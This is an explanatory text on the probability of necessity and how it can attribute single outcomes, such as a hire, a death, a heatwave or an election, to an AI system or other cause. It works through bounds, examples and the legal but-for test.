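An experiment can show that an AI system changes outcomes on average, but people often want to know about one case: this hire, this death or, as in Romania, this election. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned that question into a quantity, the *probability of necessity*. It is the probability that an outcome which followed the system's action would not have happened without it. In the notation for potential outcomes,

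PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | D = 1, Y = 1).

D = 1 means that somebody used the system, Y = 1 means that the outcome happened, and Y₀ = 0 means that the outcome would not have happened without the system.

### From an average effect to one person

Suppose a job centre runs a randomised trial of an AI system that recommends vacancies, and everyone who receives recommendations follows them. Within six months, 60% of these people find a job, compared with 50% of those without recommendations. Maya received recommendations and found a job within the six months. Would she have found one in that time without them?

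Let h be the number of people in every 100 who would find a job with the recommendations but not without them. Given h, the trial's two success rates determine how many would find a job either way, how many would find one only without the recommendations, and how many wouldn't find one in either case.

| | Would succeed without | Would fail without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed with | 60 − h | h | 60 |
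| Would fail with | h − 10 | 50 − h | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so h is between 10 and 50. Maya is one of the 60 who succeed with the recommendations, and h of those 60 needed them. If nothing else distinguishes her, the probability that she needed them is between 1/6 and 5/6. As with Leila, the flagged pupil, the range is wide because the averages don't show how many people the system hurt.

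Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. With a success rate of p₁ with the system and p₀ without it,

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

They prove that nobody can narrow this range without more data or more assumptions. The usual extra assumption is that the system never prevents the outcome, which statisticians call monotonicity. In the example, h − 10 must then be zero, and the range shrinks to a single value:

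PN = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 10/60 = 1/6.

The attribution depends heavily on the assumption that the system never prevents a success, which is hard to check. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, point out that a trial could refute the assumption by finding a lower success rate with the system, but that a higher rate doesn't confirm it. The assumption is doubtful for job recommendations anyway, since time spent on the recommended vacancies might keep somebody from getting a job they would have heard about from a friend.

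These figures also assume that the 60% and the 50% are exact. With 500 people in each group, the lower limit could be anywhere from about 7% to 26% from sampling error alone.

### How other data narrow the range

Knowing more about Maya can narrow the range. Suppose half of the job seekers are new to the area, and that 80% of the newcomers succeed with recommendations and 40% without. Among established residents, the figures are 40% and 60%. The averages are still 60% and 50%. If Maya is a newcomer, the formula gives a range of 50% to 75%. If she is an established resident, it gives 0% to 100%. Dawid and colleagues show that the split can be useful even if nobody recorded which group she belongs to. Here it doubles the lower limit, from 1/6 to 1/3. The split also shows that the recommendations hurt some established residents, so the "never hurts" assumption is false.

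Records of what people do when they are free to choose can help too. The trial's range applies to Maya only if her decision to use the system reveals nothing about her prospects, and it usually does reveal something. Tian and Pearl make use of this by combining a trial with ordinary records:

[P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(D = 1, Y = 1) ≤ PN ≤ [P(Y₀ = 0) − P(D = 0, Y = 0)] / P(D = 1, Y = 1),

where P(Y₀ = 1) and P(Y₀ = 0) come from the trial and the other terms from the records. (A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1.)

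Suppose that after the trial, the job centre offers the system to 1,000 similar people. Half of them use it, and 350 of these 500 find jobs, as do 325 of the 500 who don't use it. According to the trial, 500 of the 1,000 would have found jobs if nobody had used the system. The non-users account for 325 of those, so the other 175 are users who would have found jobs without it. Since 350 users found jobs, at least 175 of them, or 50%, needed the recommendations. The remaining 325 users would not have found jobs without the system, so at most 325 of the 350, or about 93%, needed the recommendations. The calculation is valid only if the job market is the same as it was during the trial and users didn't take jobs that non-users would otherwise have got.

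In Tian and Pearl's own, more dramatic example, a man dies after choosing to take a drug, and his family sues. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which on its own suggests a probability of only 12.5% that the drug was to blame. Outside the trial, 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users, so the drug looks safe. But the trial implies that among 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users combined, 28 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so no user would have died without the drug. It therefore killed both of the users who died, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to make the point, and real data will rarely be so decisive.

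Evidence about the steps between cause and effect mostly lowers the upper limit. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability that aspirin caused the recovery of someone who took it is between 60% and 100%. If aspirin works only through one intermediate step, and researchers know how often that step occurs with and without aspirin, the upper limit can fall to 76%, while the lower limit stays at 60%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which can tighten the limits.

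### One heatwave in two climates

Climate scientists also have to explain single events, and they cannot observe the same Earth without human emissions. They run climate models many times with those emissions and many times without, and compare the probability of an event at least as extreme with emissions (p₁) and without them (p₀). *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) shows that the probability of necessity equals 1 − p₀/p₁ under two conditions. Emissions must be set from outside the modelled climate, as they are in these experiments, and must never prevent the event. The second condition is much easier to defend for warming and heatwaves than for advice and jobs.

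A worked example for the European heatwave of 2003 uses a frequency of once in 125 years with emissions and once in 1,250 years without. The probability of necessity is then 1 − 125/1,250, or 90%. Both figures were picked from wide ranges (100 to 1,000 years and 350 to 2,500 years), so the 90% is more an illustration of the method than a reliable estimate for the heatwave.

Hannart and colleagues also calculated the *probability of sufficiency*, which is the probability that emissions would have produced the heatwave in a year without either. It was only 0.7%. Emissions were probably necessary for the heatwave, but a summer like that also needed rare weather. They compare this to a man who fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits somebody a kilometre away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, but a court would care that the victim would have been unharmed without it.

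The method is now routine. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) estimated that the daytime heat of June 2026 would have been about ten times less likely in the climate of 2003, and the night-time heat more than a hundred times less likely. By the same formula, the probability that this heat would not have occurred without the warming since 2003 is about 90% for the days and over 99% for the nights.

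Scientists can attribute part of a total to a cause without attributing any individual case to it. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, estimated 50,391 heat-related deaths in 854 cities in one summer and attributed about two-thirds of them to climate change. They didn't need to know which people would have survived in a cooler climate.

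According to the National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), confidence in attributing extreme weather is highest for heat and cold. It is lowest where records are short, or where the event depends on small-scale processes that global models represent badly, as thunderstorms and tornadoes do. An election influenced by a new AI system also has a short record and depends on small-scale processes that are hard to model.

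### What could stand in for the climate model

For hires, loans and hospital admissions, a holdout provides p₀ directly, so researchers don't need a model of society. But an election happens only once, so to copy the climate method they would have to rerun it many times with the same electorate, with and without the AI system. The obvious candidate is a simulated population in which language models play the voters.

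*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated populations on 30 social experiments whose results in humans are known. Eight models predicted the direction of each effect, then acted as the participants in each experiment. The best model predicted the right direction 92% of the time. When it simulated the participants, the effect went the right way in 66% of runs and the wrong way in 21%. In experiments on networks and communication, the models' simulations were right barely more often than wrong. Results also worsened as the number of steps between cause and outcome grew, and rewording one shared instruction changed the best model's score substantially.

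Zheng and colleagues explain how a model can represent people's beliefs accurately and still simulate their behaviour badly. If people cooperate only when they believe it benefits them, a policy that convinces more of them should increase cooperation. A model might reproduce those beliefs perfectly but still cooperate every time because its training favours helpfulness. The policy would then have no effect in the simulation. Political persuasion spreads through networks over months, so it is the kind of problem these simulations handled worst.

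The evidence is more favourable for small groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recreated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o, an older model. The simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. They recommend using such simulations to choose which experiments to run with people, which is sensible. But the probability of necessity depends on the size of an effect as well as its direction.

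*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found that models had more difficulty with the size of effects. The study used three models to simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' answers were about as close to people's real answers as those of a simple regression, but their estimates of the effects were off by about nine percentage points, twice the regression's error. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made the effect estimates less accurate. Errors were largest for behaviour, partly because the models tied behaviour too closely to beliefs. The models were small and already dated, so newer ones may do better. In the job centre example, though, an error of up to nine points in p₀ could put the lower limit for Maya anywhere from 2%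 to 32%.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer approach, which uses data from real people to correct the simulated answers. Under explicit assumptions, this gives valid estimates of causal effects that are more precise than estimates from the human data alone. The approach could make a persuasion experiment cheaper, but it can't supply human data from an election that never took place.

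### Several causes, later outcomes and different routes

Even with a perfect simulation, the probability of necessity can give strange results. Suppose an employer uses two AI screening tools and rejects anyone whom either tool rejects. Both reject the same applicant. If the employer had used only one of the tools, it would still have rejected him, so each tool's probability of necessity is zero, even though he would have been interviewed if neither had been used. Calculating the probability of necessity for the two tools together avoids this problem. The same applies when several chatbots give the same advice, because if one were removed, users would hear it from another.

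If the employer instead rejects only applicants whom both tools reject, each tool has a probability of necessity of 100%. These probabilities can add up to 200% because, as Dawid and colleagues explain, causes don't exclude one another, so it is better to speak of "a cause" than "the cause". In an election won by 2,000 votes, a chatbot, a television advert and a rainy afternoon could each have been necessary, and attributing the result to one would not leave less to attribute to the others.

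The order of events sometimes matters too. If the first tool rejected an application before it reached the second, most people would say that the first tool caused the rejection, even though the second would have rejected it too. Tian and Pearl accept that their probabilities are too crude for processes with several stages, and that a fuller definition of causation has to include the steps in between.

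Some outcomes would have happened without the system, but later. Suppose 80% of job seekers find work within a year whether or not they receive the recommendations. The system may have been necessary for Maya to find a job within six months but not within twelve. Because everyone eventually dies, an outcome involving death has to be defined as death by a certain date, and the amount of life lost is often a better measure than whether the person died by then.

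Hannart and colleagues show that the correct probabilities of necessity and sufficiency depend heavily on the time window being asked about. For a heatwave in 2003 in particular, the probability of necessity was 90% and the probability of sufficiency was under 1%. For at least one such heatwave in 200 years, both were about 80%, on the simplifying assumption that the yearly risk stayed constant.

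A system can also change how an outcome comes about without changing whether it does, as in operative self-fulfilment. If Maya would have found a job elsewhere, the recommendations were necessary for her to work at this firm but not for her to be employed. The more narrowly the outcome is described, the more things count as necessary for it. If the outcome is that she signed the contract at 10:42, almost anything that happened that morning was necessary. An evaluator should therefore choose the description before looking at the evidence, and base it on what matters to the people affected.

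### The but-for test in court

To decide whether a defendant caused a particular harm, courts usually start with the but-for test, which is met if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that Australian legislation similarly requires the breach of duty to have been "a necessary condition" of the harm. The probability of necessity is the probability that the but-for test is met. A civil claim typically requires a probability above 50%, and a criminal conviction requires near certainty.

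Tian and Pearl report that courts have often looked for a relative risk above 2, meaning that the outcome is more than twice as common with the exposure as without it. If the comparison is fair, the probability of necessity must then exceed 50%. But as *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* stresses, a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below 50%.

| Outcome with the system | Outcome without it | Probability of necessity | More likely than not? |
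|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 58% to 100% | Yes |
| 60% | 50% | 17% to 83% | Unclear |
| 90% | 80% | 11% to 22% | No |

In the bottom row, the outcome is common even without the system, so few people could have needed the system to reach it. In the middle row, the claim might still be right even though the relative risk is only 1.2. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide when the best available answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8".

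Courts depart from the but-for test when the test would give absurd results. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts have held each person who started a fire responsible, although neither fire was necessary. By the same reasoning, if two screening tools would each have rejected an applicant, the maker of one shouldn't escape liability just because the other would have led to the same result.

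Passing the test isn't always enough, either. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) says criminal courts also ask whether the conduct was a close enough, or proximate, cause, and that an unforeseeable later event can break the chain of causation. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives an example in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob drops a cigarette in it. The law treats Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he was malicious, even though the fire wouldn't have started without her petrol in either case.

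This matters for AI because a person usually acts between a recommendation and its outcome. A recruiter who rejects everyone the system marks down resembles the careless Bob, and a developer could easily have foreseen that behavior. A recruiter who uses the system as cover for deliberate discrimination is closer to the malicious Bob, even though the statistics could be identical in the two cases.

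### Can anyone attribute a single social outcome?

Hannart and colleagues reject the climatologist Kevin Trenberth's argument that no one can assert that a particular factor caused an event, because every event has many causes. They reply that this would make something a cause only if it were both necessary and sufficient, a standard that hardly anything meets.

That reply answers the argument from many causes, but for social outcomes, getting suitable evidence is a bigger obstacle than the logic. Tian and Pearl assume in their calculations that people's potential outcomes stay the same between the study and the case in question. They consider this reasonable for a patient's response to a drug but less so in an economy, where people constantly react to events and to one another. Last year's trial of a recommendation system may be weak evidence about whether the system caused a hire this year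 if employers have since started using AI too.

The opposite view is that a range can be good enough to act on. For example, the ranges in the top and bottom rows of the table would each settle a civil claim. Many decisions also don't require individual attribution. A job centre deciding whether to keep its system needs to know that the system produces ten extra jobs per 100 people, but not whether Maya's job is one of them. If a screening tool wrongly denies 100 in every 1,000 applicants an interview, a regulator could penalise the company for the total without identifying the 100, much as Barnes and colleagues counted total deaths.

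Refusing to attribute anything can also lead officials to overlook outcomes they could have changed. Zezulka and Genin warn that when forecasts of high risk come true, officials may take this as evidence that the outcomes were unavoidable. In Swiss employment records, they found that high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective training, although these workers stood to gain the most from it. An official who believed that no worker's long unemployment could be attributed to anything would have had no reason to look for that pattern.

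There is a strong case for using ranges for repeated decisions with a trial behind them, provided that people report the whole range and not just the end that suits them. But for a single close election, p₀ has to come from a model that nobody can test against the election that didn't happen, and the resulting range may run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Lawmakers can still forbid a company from secretly instructing its chatbot to favour a candidate, even if the instruction doesn't change the result.
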